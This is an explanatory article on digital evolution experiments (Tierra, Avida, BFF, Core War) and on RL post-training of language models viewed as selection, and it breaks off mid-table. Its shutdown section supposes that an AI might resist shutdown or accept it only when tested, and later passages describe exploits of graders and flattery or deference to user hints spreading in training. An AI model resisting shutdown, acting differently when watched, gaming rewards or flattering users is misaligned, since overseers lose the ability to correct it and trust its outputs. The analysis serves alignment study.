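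The parasite copies itself faster because it is shorter. The ancestor executes about ten instructions for each one it copies, so leaving out 35 saves the parasite roughly 350 of the 813 steps the ancestor needs for each copy after its first. The host loses nothing directly, because the parasite runs the borrowed code on its own processor. But the two compete for memory, and the parasite breeds faster.

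Even so, the parasites don't drive these hosts extinct. When hosts become rare, most parasites have no copy procedure within range. Their searches fail, and the reaper kills them sooner because of these errors. The parasites die off and the hosts recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles. A copy procedure becomes more useful as it becomes rarer, whereas the functions that Ostrowski stopped rewarding gained no value from being rare.

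Over about a billion executed instructions, the contest produced several more types.

| Type | Genome length | Difference from earlier types |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Written by Ray |
| Parasite | 45 | Lacks the copy procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | Keeps out the 45-instruction parasite |
| Second parasite | 51 | Has seven instructions in place of one, and gets past the resistance |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and takes over parasites' processors |
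| Cooperator | 61 | Replicates only beside similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Exploits the cooperators |

Ray identified the resistance by running hosts and parasites together. When he placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts, it reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas it coexisted with the ancestor indefinitely. He also tested 15 parasites, each 51 instructions long, against the resistant host, and only one could invade.

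Hyperparasites exploited parasites in turn. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copy procedure, control passes to the hyperparasite's reproduction loop and never returns to the parasite. After every copy, the loop measures the hyperparasite again and stores its address and length in the registers of the parasite's processor, which then copies the hyperparasite.

This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives, in which cooperators evolved. A cooperator finds its own beginning by jumping to a template at the end of the program just before it in memory, and execution then continues into the cooperator's first instruction. Sharing templates let cooperators use shorter ones of three instructions, and Ray thinks selection favoured this because it shortened the genome. Cheats then settled between the cooperators and captured the jumps that passed from one to the next.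 A cooperator seems to lose very little by catching a neighbour's jump, so this is not self-sacrifice.

Little of Ray's design survived intact. Parasites dropped the copy procedure, and hyperparasites changed how it ended. In a separate run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program whose copy loop copied three instructions per pass instead of one. The ancestor's method of measuring itself with templates lasted better, but cooperators needed a neighbour to do this. In one run, programs lost the template at their end, so they measured the distance to their middle and doubled it. Replication persisted throughout, but this is weak evidence about other designed traits because selection in Tierra favours only replication.

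The outcome also depended on how Ray divided processor time. He studied parasites mainly in populations where he favoured short programs, and the smallest self-copier that evolved had only 22 instructions. His runs that gave no length an advantage show that a design can look stable for a very long time and then disappear quickly. Genomes in those runs stayed near 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then grew to between 400 and 800 within one or two million more.

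Parasites may protect some designs. Ray turned mutation off and started a population with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million executed instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he added a parasite to the same mixture, 15 of the 20 survived. He describes only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce so many types. He illustrates the stages with individual programs but doesn't count how many runs reached each stage, so it is hard to know how typical the sequence was.

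### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, used neither a hand-written ancestor nor Tierra's write protection. Their main system, BFF, is a soup of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. In each round, it joins strings in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program and splits it again. It has no reward table. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte or form a loop.

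In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Later replicators sometimes replaced the earliest ones. In a run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared around round 2,355 but could not tolerate zeros in the code. After a period of "zero-poisoning", a different family took over. In another version, which used the instruction set of the Z80 microprocessor, the first replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time. Replicators that copied whole blocks of memory usually replaced them.

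The team also tested adding a replicator to a random soup. Replicators then took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs, compared with three runs in 1,000 when none was added. The team calls the added replicator hand-written, although it was a tidied version of one that had evolved. A lone replicator is the second program in its pair half of the time, and the first program may then overwrite it, so even a design that copies itself well can vanish in its first few encounters.

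Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), whose team shares two members with the earlier one, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They built a detector that recognises a single replicator before it spreads. The BFF system went through an average of five million programs before producing a replicator. Generating strings at random took 29 million if every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 if half of the bytes were instructions. Random variation can thus find replicators faster than interaction if somebody chooses a favourable mix of bytes. Replicators still need interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how programs could combine copied fragments, replicators continued to appear but no longer took over.

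### Contests with past champions

Other programs can be the main source of selection even when people decide what gets copied. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project by MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate programs that compete in Core War, the game from which the field grew. In a battle between two programs, the survivors at each moment share the points for that moment. If one program dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and its opponent gets 1.5.

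The researchers first evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. Collectively, the specialists could beat or draw with 96.3 per cent of these programs, but a single specialist could do so against only 27.9 per cent on average, so most of what it had evolved was useful against its own target and few others.

In the main experiment, each round produced a new program that had to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, the champions became better at beating human-written programs they had not faced before. They also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their source code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak, and at the observed rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Kumar and colleagues compared runs with one another, so their measurements don't show how much of each starting program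 survived.

Keeping old opponents made the contest more stable. When new programs had to beat only the latest champion, the champions often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Testing against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent. In Tierra, by contrast, defences against an extinct parasite no longer help, and mutations can erode them. The archive of champions is a form of breeder selection, since the researchers store the old programs and make new ones face them.

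### When helping others pays

None of these programs gives up its own offspring for the sake of others. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours a trait that does so. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipients. Platt and Bever define both as changes in relative fitness. Relatedness, r, depends on how much more likely the recipients are than other organisms to carry the trait. An organism can pass on its genes through its own offspring or its relatives' offspring, and the American Genetic Association explains that altruism may evolve when the gain through relatives exceeds the cost.

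Suppose that a fifth of a population carries a helping trait. Each carrier gives up 0.2 offspring, and its neighbours leave 0.5 more between them. Offspring settle near their parents, so 60 per cent of a carrier's neighbours also carry the trait, compared with 10 per cent of a non-carrier's neighbours. If everyone would otherwise leave one offspring, the averages are:

- Carriers: 1 − 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.10
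- Non-carriers: 1 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 1.05

Relatedness, r, is the share of carriers among carriers' neighbours minus their share among non-carriers' neighbours, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. That makes rb 0.25, which is more than the cost of 0.2, so the trait spreads. If we scatter the same organisms at random, 20 per cent of everyone's neighbours are carriers and r falls to zero. Carriers now leave 0.9 offspring and non-carriers 1.1, so the trait declines even though it provides the same benefit as before.

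The rule follows from the selection term in Price's equation. Let z be 1 for a carrier and 0 for anyone else, and let y be the share of carriers among an organism's neighbours. The number of offspring is then 1 − cz + by, and its covariance with z is

−c Var(z) + b Cov(y, z)

Dividing by Var(z), the variance of z, gives rb − c, where r is Cov(y, z)/Var(z). Selection favours the trait when rb − c is positive. Copying errors also affect whether the trait persists, through the equation's other term. If r stays at 0.5 in the example, carriers have a 5 per cent advantage while the trait is rare, so copying errors will remove the trait if they break it in more than about 4.8 per cent of offspring.

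Researchers have tested the rule by evolving robots in groups of eight for 500 generations, with group members ranging from clones to non-relatives. Laurent Keller, one of the researchers, said the results mirrored the rule "remarkably well", according to Scientific American's *Robots Evolve to Look Out for Their Own*.

There is some dispute over whether altruism always requires relatedness. Martin Nowak has argued that it can evolve just because organisms interact with their neighbours. Why Evolution Is True's *How does altruism evolve?* disputes this, citing a paper in which Kay, Keller and Lehmann conclude that local interaction favours altruism only when it results in neighbours being relatives. The disagreement may be partly about what "relatedness" means, because if r is measured as in the example, any arrangement that surrounds helpers with other helpers raises it.

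### Programmed death in Avida

Some single-celled organisms destroy themselves, and biologists disagree about how this began. Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, used Avida to test whether benefits to relatives alone could be enough for this behavior to evolve.

The researchers added a suicide instruction to the language but left it out of the ancestor, so it could appear only by mutation. An organism that executed it had a 5 per cent chance of dying. The low chance matters because an instruction that always killed its carriers before they reproduced would leave none to benefit. They also switched off the rewards for logic functions and fixed the genome length at 100 instructions.

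A death affected the organisms up to two cells away, at most 24 of them. They counted as kin if their genomes differed from the dying organism's in at most three positions. In the direct treatment, a death multiplied the kin's processor speed by five. In the indirect treatment, it divided the speed of non-kin by five, which helped kin by weakening their competitors. Both changes took effect in the recipients' offspring. In the controls, a death affected no other organisms. Each treatment had 30 populations, which ran for about 2,000 generations.

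Vostinar and colleagues also varied the number of differences allowed among kin. The table gives the percentage of organisms that attempted suicide.

| Differences allowed among kin | Direct benefit | Indirect benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical genomes only) | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 12.52% or 10.32% | 7.11% |
| 100 (everyone) | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Control, no effect on others | 0.09% | 0.09% |

They give both figures for the direct treatment with three differences and do not explain the discrepancy. Both are more than 100 times the control's figure, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which is right. Far fewer organisms killed themselves than tried to. If each organism in the 12.52 per cent tried once, about 0.6 per cent of the population would have died.

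Suicide almost disappeared when every organism counted as kin, but for different reasons under Hamilton's rule in each treatment. With direct benefits, the help went to carriers and non-carriers alike, so relatedness (r) was close to zero. With indirect benefits, no organism counted as non-kin, so a death harmed no competitors and the benefit (b) was zero.

A very strict definition of kin also limited how many kin each death benefited. Early in the direct runs, the average was 7.3 when only identical genomes counted as kin, compared with 19.7 when the instruction allowed three differences. The looser definition therefore gave a larger total benefit while still excluding many non-carriers. However, suicide never evolved in some direct runs, under conditions where the indirect version always produced at least some.

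The experiment is good evidence that kin selection can make self-sacrifice evolve, but the set-up favoured that result. A single mutation could create the whole behaviour, and the instruction compared genomes perfectly, so organisms did not have to evolve a way to recognise their relatives.

Vostinar and colleagues did not vary whether relatives lived nearby, since newborns always settled next to their parents. An earlier experiment, described in *Kin Selection* (Goings, Clune and colleagues, 2004), did vary this. It let Avida organisms explode and kill unrelated neighbours. *More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) reports that this behaviour was most likely to evolve where organisms had a high chance of being surrounded by kin, and less likely in a well-mixed world that scattered relatives at random. The rule predicts this, because mixing lowers r without changing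 what an explosion does.

Many explosions would be wasted, because an organism surrounded only by relatives has no competitors to kill. Johnson and colleagues added an instruction that checks what proportion of the surrounding cells contain relatives, and another that can trigger an explosion only when a chosen register is set to "true". By default, the check sets this register to "true" when relatives are scarce. Organisms evolved to use both instructions, executing the check about once each and the exploding instruction about twice, compared with 0.04 times for an instruction that did nothing. Organisms that could check first killed more competitors per explosion and won contests against those that exploded without checking.

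### Cheats among relatives

The most likely cheat is a close relative. If a mutation breaks only the suicide instruction in one offspring, its genome differs from its parent's in a single position, so it still counts as kin under the three-difference rule. It receives the fivefold bonus when a neighbour dies but never risks dying itself.

For each death, Vostinar and colleagues counted the neighbours that were classed as kin but lacked the suicide instruction. After 2,000 updates of the direct treatment, the average was 4.7. When every organism was classed as kin, it was 18.3. Genetic similarity is thus an imperfect guide to which organisms carry the trait, and it gets worse as the definition of kin loosens. Restricting help to identical genomes excludes new cheats, but it also excludes carriers with harmless mutations elsewhere in the genome.

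Goings and colleagues studied "kin-cheaters", which take their relatives' help without returning it. These cheats could outcompete the altruists, which made the researchers question how stable altruism among kin is. They then found some conditions in which it could persist despite the cheats.

A self-sacrificing trait can last even if cheats do better than altruists in every neighbourhood. Cheats that crowd out the altruists around them receive no more help, while neighbourhoods with many altruists send more offspring into the surrounding space. The trait persists if altruists spread into new neighbourhoods faster than cheats take over old ones. Mixing the population removes this protection because cheats then always have altruists nearby.

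### Accepting shutdown

An AI system that lets people switch it off resembles an organism that dies for its neighbours, because both may benefit others by stopping. This is only an analogy. An Avida organism that dies leaves no more offspring, but switching off one running copy of an AI model leaves the stored model intact, and its developer can start another copy. Accepting shutdown might therefore not reduce the number of copies made of a model, unless the developer withdraws it for good.

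The suicide instruction spread in Avida because the organisms that gained from a death often carried the instruction themselves. When an AI system accepts shutdown, the people who benefit do not carry its code, so kin selection does not support the trait. It would last only if people preferred to keep and copy systems that accept shutdown. Under this breeder selection, a system could succeed by accepting shutdown only when somebody is testing for it.

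The organisms in these experiments did not obey anyone either. They died at random as a result of executing an instruction, whereas an AI system might foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it.

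## Conditions that make traits last longer

Copying errors caused many of the losses in these experiments, but an error that ruins one program may leave another unharmed. Mutational robustness is a measure of how little a random change harms a program on average. Researchers measure it by running the program's mutants, whereas they measure fitness by running the program itself. The two properties are separate, because a program that copies itself quickly may fail after almost any change to its code, while a slower one may tolerate most changes.

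A function that tolerates errors can persist with a smaller reward. For example, if a quarter of the errors in a 28-instruction version of EQU did no harm, the benefit EQU needs to persist at Nelson and Sanford's default error rate would fall from about 27 per cent to about 20 per cent.

### Survival of the flattest

In *Evolution of mutational robustness*, Wilke and Adami (2003) calculate a strain's growth rate by multiplying its copying speed by the share of its offspring that are viable. Suppose that each mutation either kills a program or has no effect. If a copy contains μ mutations on average and a fraction α of all mutations are lethal, the viable share is e^(−αμ). A strain with copying speed σ then grows at the rate

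σe^(−αμ)

In one example, strain A copies itself 10 per cent faster than strain B, but mutations are twice as likely to kill A (α is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B).

| Mutations per copy (μ) | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The two strains grow equally fast when μ = ln(1.1)/(0.4 − 0.2), which is about 0.48. At higher mutation rates, B wins even though it replicates more slowly, because a larger share of its offspring keep most of their parent's fitness. On a fitness landscape, A occupies a high, narrow peak and B a lower, flatter one, so mutations tend to reduce fitness more in A than in B.

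Wilke and Adami tested the idea in Avida with Jia Lan Wang, Ofria and Lenski, and published the results in 2001. They let each of 40 strains evolve twice for 1,000 generations, once at a low mutation rate and once at a rate four times higher. The organisms that evolved at the low rate tended to copy themselves faster. They then chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed and made the partners compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster partner copied itself at least 50 per cent faster in every pair, and more than ten times as fast in two of them. In all 12 pairs, the faster partner won at low mutation rates and died out at high ones. In one pair, the outcome switched at about 1.25 mutations per genome.

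When Caltech announced the results, it explained that a slower replicator can beat a faster one if mutations harm the slower one less on average. The team called this "survival of the flattest".

The formula also sets a limit on this effect. Robustness would help most if every mutation killed one strain and no mutation harmed the other. Even then, the robust strain would win only if its rival were less than e^μ times as fast. At 0.1 mutations per genome, robustness can't overcome a speed advantage of more than about 10.5 per cent. At the 0.85 mutations per genome in Nelson and Sanford's default runs, it could overcome a rival at most 2.3 times as fast.

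A slower mutant also has to start as a single organism among faster rivals. According to Wilke and Adami, it has a chance of taking over only if its descendants would eventually outgrow the established strain. That chance depends mainly on how its mutated descendants fare and very little on its own copying speed.

Selection for robustness does not necessarily protect a designed trait. In experiments with fixed genome length, organisms at high mutation rates seemed to become robust by encoding their functions in a more fault-tolerant way. Wilke and Adami write that this can involve adding redundancy, but also losing highly optimized functions. They say they don't fully understand what makes a genome robust.

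If mutation pressure caused organisms to lose functions in Nelson and Sanford's low-reward runs, this was the same effect, because the organisms without a function were slower but less fragile.

Evidence from living things came later. In 2003, Wilke and Adami knew of no clear case of a slower virus displacing a faster one through robustness. In an often-cited study, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over when it made up a tenth of the population but not when it made up a thousandth. Random drift could also explain that result. By 2017, LaBar and Adami could cite several experiments in which microbes had evolved greater robustness to mutation.

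### Robustness to random drift

Genotypes from populations of 100 lost less fitness to random drift than those from populations of 10,000. To find out why, LaBar and Adami made all 1,250 possible single substitutions in each genotype and measured the effects. The table gives the median share of each kind of mutation.

| Effect on fitness | Genotypes from small populations | Genotypes from large populations |
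|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Harmful, by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Harmful, by 5% or more | 8% | 5% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

The average mutant had about 61 per cent of its parent's fitness in both groups, so by that measure the genotypes from small populations were no more robust to mutation. They were robust to random drift because few of their possible mutations were both harmful and too mild for selection to remove.

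Suppose two programs each copy themselves about 10 per cent faster than their ancestor. One gained this speed from ten improvements of 1 per cent each, and the other from a single improvement of 10 per cent. In a population of 50, selection barely acts on differences of 1 per cent, so chance can undo the small improvements one after another. Selection usually removes organisms that lose the single large improvement.

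LaBar and Adami also built a mathematical model with two fitness peaks. A population reaches the higher peak through n small improvements, and the other peak, which is lower by ε, through one large improvement. Populations mostly end up on the lower peak if they have fewer organisms than

N = 1 + (n − 1) ln(1/κ)/(2ε)

κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. If κ is 0.01 and the second peak is 1 per cent lower, the critical population size is about 231 organisms when the higher peak takes two steps and about 922 when it takes five. A design that depends on more small steps needs a larger population to persist.

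Small populations normally evolve designs that are robust to random drift because they can't keep the fragile ones, not because robustness gives organisms an advantage. When LaBar and Adami prevented harmful mutations from entering small populations, these became as fit as the large ones but also more fragile. About 19 per cent of their possible mutations were slightly harmful, compared with 11 per cent before. They later lost a median of 5 per cent of their fitness to random drift, compared with 1 per cent.

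The researchers did not reward logic functions in this experiment, so organisms could improve only by copying themselves faster. When functions are rewarded, most of the genome encodes them, and breaking one usually lowers fitness so much that few mutations are only slightly harmful. The findings therefore apply more to a trait that depends on many small improvements than to a function with a large bonus, which is rarely lost to random drift.

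### Rewards that come and go

Designers may also change what they reward. In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) started 150 populations from an organism that performed XOR and EQU with closely intertwined code. They always rewarded XOR with an eightfold bonus. EQU earned a 32-fold bonus, but on a different schedule in each of three groups of 50 populations:

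- Constant: the bonus was always available.
- Mild alternation: the bonus disappeared for half of each cycle.
- Harsh alternation: for half of each cycle, a penalty replaced the bonus and divided the organism's processor speed by 32.

The experiment ran for 200 cycles of about 30 generations each. EQU remained common under constant rewards. Under mild alternation, fewer organisms performed it during each unrewarded phase, but the number recovered once the bonus returned. Under harsh alternation, it disappeared abruptly in each penalty phase and came back quickly afterward.

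Under mild alternation, the dips grew deeper over time, probably because the two functions came to share less code. In the populations with constant rewards, most of the instructions used for either function were used for both. Under alternating rewards, EQU came to depend mostly on its own instructions and shared only a small core with the other function, so it lost much of the protection that shared code gives.

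Populations under harsh alternation lost EQU but kept the ability to regain it. Their genomes still contained unchanged instructions that had once been part of a function, and later mutations could bring them back into use. These populations also changed faster, with a single lineage taking over the whole population 88 times on average, compared with 21 times under mild alternation and 18 under constant rewards.

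If a designer needs a function without interruption, the ability to regain it is a poor substitute. A designer who checks only during rewarded phases can also wrongly conclude that the function was never lost. Similarly, a trait that the designer wants to eliminate can disappear and later return. About 15 generations of severe punishment made EQU disappear, but the populations could still regain it.

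Kumawat and colleagues measured this ability directly. They alternated populations between two environments. Each environment doubled an organism's merit for performing certain functions and multiplied it by 0.8 for performing functions the other environment rewarded. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common genotype from each population, tested all of its single and double mutants (more than three million per genotype), and counted those that were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment.

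| Environment | Median number of mutants adapted to the opposite environment |
|---|---|
| Constant (first environment) | 1 |
| Switching every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switching every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| Random set of rewards every 30 generations | 16 |

Among genotypes that had evolved with the environment switching every 30 generations, about 1.5 per cent of mutants were already suited to the other environment. If that share holds for single mutants, a population of 22,500 would produce about 30 such organisms per generation before any switch. The surviving lineages in these populations adapted fully within a median of three updates after a switch, or about a third of a generation, compared with 19 updates for lineages that had evolved with a switch every 300 generations.

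The ability to regain an abandoned function readily evolved only when the same environments kept returning. Random environmental changes at the same pace produced hardly any of it. The ability also depended on how often the rewards returned, as genotypes that evolved with 300 generations between switches had only a tenth as many suitable mutants as those that evolved with more frequent switches. A designer can't conclude from these results that an abandoned function will come back readily after thousands of generations.

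In another set of runs, Kumawat and colleagues let offspring inherit their parent's error rate with small random changes, so that the rate could evolve. The rate started at 0.001 per instruction. It fell to a median of 0.0000074 in the constant environment, but only to 0.00092 when the environment switched every 30 generations. At the lower rate, copying errors would break a nine-instruction function in about one copy in 15,000, compared with about one in 120 at the higher rate. Steady rewards can therefore protect a function both by favouring the organisms that perform it and by favouring accurate copying.

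Accurate copying made it harder to adapt to new tasks. The researchers moved the evolved organisms to an environment with 127 unfamiliar tasks. Organisms that had evolved high error rates in the alternating environment evolved the ability to perform a median of 42.3 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. Organisms from the constant environments evolved fewer than the ancestor did. The same differences appeared when the researchers transferred the evolved error rates to organisms from the runs with a fixed rate. A ready supply of mutants suited to old environments gave no measurable help with the new tasks.

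After alternating the rewards, Canino-Koning and colleagues also introduced unfamiliar tasks. Populations that had evolved under mild alternation adapted to these tasks better than populations from the harsh alternation, which had repeatedly lost genetic diversity as single lineages took over.

### Choosing parents when several traits matter

Under breeder selection, the designer's rule for choosing parents also affects which traits last. If the designer copies the candidates with the highest total score across all the desired traits, a rare trait can disappear because its few carriers score badly on the others. Multi-objective selection avoids this by considering each trait separately.

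Lalejini, Dolson and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution*, compared several rules for choosing parent populations in a simulation of how biologists breed microbes. In each cycle, 96 populations of up to 1,000 digital organisms evolved separately for 25 to 35 generations. The software then counted how many organisms in each population had performed each of 18 desired functions, chose the parent populations, and started every new population from a small sample of its parent. The researchers ran 50 replicates of 2,000 cycles for each rule.

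Organisms gained nothing by performing the 18 functions and lost time they could have spent copying themselves. Selection within each population therefore worked against the functions, while the choice of parents at the end of each cycle favoured them.

Lexicase selection, one of the multi-objective rules, chooses each parent as follows:

1. Start with all the populations as candidates.
2. Put the desired functions in a random order.
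3. Keep only the candidates that did best on the first function.
4. Among those, keep only the ones that did best on the next function, and continue until one candidate remains.
5. If several candidates remain after the last function, choose one of them at random.

The software reshuffles the functions before choosing the next parent. The numbers in the hypothetical example below are counts of organisms that performed each function.

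| Population | AND | XOR | EQU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 700 | 100 | 0 | 800 |
| Q | 200 | 300 | 0 | 500 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A rule that copies only the population with the highest total always chooses P, so EQU is lost at once. Lexicase selection chooses P when AND comes first, Q when XOR comes first and R when EQU comes first, so each has a one-in-three chance of becoming any given parent.

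The researchers also tried a multi-objective rule called non-dominated elite selection, which removes a population only if another does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. P, Q and R would all survive. With 18 functions, few populations meet that condition for removal. The rule kept an average of 83 of the 96 as parents, so selection was weak.

Lexicase selection had its clearest advantage in a preliminary test in which the software scored and copied individual programs, instead of organisms copying themselves. In 47 of 50 runs, it had produced a program that performed all 22 functions after 55,000 generations. Elite selection, which copies the candidate with the highest total score, did so in one run, and no other selection rule succeeded.

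In the microbe simulation, a function counted if at least 50 organisms performed it. Lexicase selection again did best, both in the number of functions the best single population performed and in the number all 96 populations performed between them. Non-dominated elite selection came second on both measures. The differences between the best single populations were statistically significant but "not necessarily substantial", and no population performed all 18 functions under any selection rule.

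Lexicase selection did better because its parents differed from one another, not because it chose more of them. It used an average of 12 different parent populations per cycle, about as many as the rule that took the top 10 per cent, and far fewer than the 50 used by tournament selection, which picks the population with the highest total score from each random group of four. In their reply to reviewers, Lalejini and colleagues write that rules based on total scores have no mechanism for maintaining diversity. They compare this with an experiment in which researchers repeatedly selected the top quarter of bacterial communities. After six rounds, every community descended from the one that had ranked first at the start.

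Lexicase selection has a drawback for a designer who wants all the traits in a single population. Lalejini and colleagues repeated the experiment so that performing any of the 18 functions also sped up the organism. Lexicase selection now produced sets of specialist populations that together covered all 18 functions in 30 of 50 runs, but its best single populations performed fewer functions than the best ones under the other selection rules. Populations that went through no selection between cycles together covered more functions than populations chosen by their total scores.

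Lexicase selection might also protect exploits. A population that subverted the measure for just one of 18 functions could win whenever that function came first in the order. It would supply about five of the 96 parents in each cycle, even if it did nothing the designer wanted.

These experiments started with organisms that could only copy themselves, so they show which rules help populations gain and keep several functions, but not how long a hand-written trait would last. The mechanism should still help such a trait last, provided the designer measures it separately.

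### What a designer sets and what evolves unasked

The experimenter sets the population size, the schedule of rewards, any rule for choosing parents and usually the error rate. Robustness to mutation, robustness to random drift and the ability to regain old functions all evolve without anyone selecting for them. Copying accuracy can also evolve if organisms inherit their own error rates; otherwise the experimenter sets it.

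Conditions that protect a trait now can make it easier to lose later. Accurate copying preserves a rewarded function, but it also weakens selection for code that tolerates errors. The fast-replicating strains in the 2001 experiment had evolved at a low mutation rate, and they lost every contest once that rate was raised high enough. Constant rewards keep a function common but leave few mutants that could restore a different one.

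The protections that evolve without being designed also depend on what actually earns the reward, not on what the designer meant to reward. If organisms earn it through an exploit, frequent copying errors will favour versions of the exploit that are harder to break. If the opportunity to use the exploit comes and goes regularly, the population may evolve to regain the exploit quickly.

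## Continued training of language models as a form of selection

Developers of language models also use selection, but they select text instead of programs. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt. After training it to predict existing text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader can be a program, another model or a person. People decide what the grader rewards, so this is breeder selection.

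The population is the set of responses that the model could write. Each update multiplies the probability of each possible response by some factor, although responses don't copy themselves. A response with a factor of 1.2 becomes 20 per cent more common, like a genotype that leaves 20 per cent more offspring than average. A designed trait, such as honesty, appears in some share of the responses, and training can raise or lower that share.

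### What one update does

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the software compares each response's score with the group's average. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an "advantage" of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The software then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to selection.

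The biggest difference between a language model and a population of digital organisms is that one set of weights produces all of the model's responses. Training that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to prompts the developer never used, whereas an Avida organism that gains processor time leaves its neighbours' genomes unchanged. Pleiotropy is therefore normal in a language model, and nobody can map it by knocking out instructions one at a time, as can be done with 59 instructions in Avida.

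The changes to the weights are also directed rather than random. The software calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the training objective, and uses it to move all the trainable weights at once in a favourable direction. The randomness comes mainly from which prompts and responses the software samples, and it can make otherwise identical runs diverge, much as random drift does in small populations.

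Copying a model's weights normally introduces no errors, so a trait faces no steady mutation pressure and needs no minimum reward to survive copying. The condition s > u/(1 − u) therefore has no direct counterpart. A trait can still disappear when updates aimed at something else change the weights behind it. Developers can reduce that risk by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, which gives some protection even to traits that the grader does not score. Avida and Tierra have no mechanism that pulls a population back towards its ancestor.

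### The Price equation for responses

The equation that describes gains and losses in digital organisms also applies here. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it from the probabilities of a model's responses. Let P be the probability of a particular prompt and response before an update, and P′ the probability afterwards. Let z be a score for how much of the trait the response has, and let w = P′/P. The trait's average level before the update is

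E(z) = ΣPz

where E is an average over the old probabilities. Since P′ = wP, the level after the update is

ΣP′z = ΣPwz = E(wz)

The new probabilities must add up to 1, so E(w) = 1. The change in the trait's level is therefore

E(wz) − E(z) = E(wz) − E(w)E(z) = Cov(w, z)

This is the selection term of the Price equation. The derivation holds only if the update makes no new responses possible. A change in the scores themselves adds the transmission term E(wΔz).

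In the hypothetical example below, an update makes every correct response 20 per cent more likely and every wrong response 20 per cent less likely. Flattery does not affect the grade, but the model flatters more often in its correct responses.

| Response | Probability before | w | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flattering | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Correct, plain | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
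| Wrong, flattering | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Flattery rises from 40 to 44 per cent of responses, and the covariance is 0.04. If flattery had been equally common in right and wrong answers, its share would not have changed.

The transmission term is zero for traits that a reader could identify from the text alone, because a flattering response is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term may not be zero for a pattern inside the network, because training may change how the model represents a concept, so that a fixed measurement no longer detects it.

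Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a simple table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. They varied how common the trait was among high-quality responses and rewarded quality alone. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that no response displayed could not change.

For a trait with fixed scores, the equation is true by arithmetic, so it could not have failed this check. Comparing it with measurements from a real model tests whether a modest sample of responses is enough to estimate the covariance. The estimate also requires the model's weights from after the update, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting, not a way to forecast training.

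Their definition of hitchhiking is also broad, covering any trait that the reward does not explicitly target and whose average selection term is not zero. With fixed scores, that means any untargeted trait that changes, even if the change is due to chance or a side effect of the shared weights. To demonstrate hitchhiking in the narrower sense used for digital organisms, an experiment must show that the trait spread because it occurred together with something rewarded.

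### Learning to copy a hint

For their main test, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options, and the prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training condition, and a control condition had no suggestion. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

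The researchers measured deference with another 512 questions, each asked in two prompts that suggested different wrong answers. They counted how often the model chose the first wrong answer when the prompt suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when the prompt suggested the other one. A model that ignored suggestions would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1.

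| Accuracy of suggestions in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
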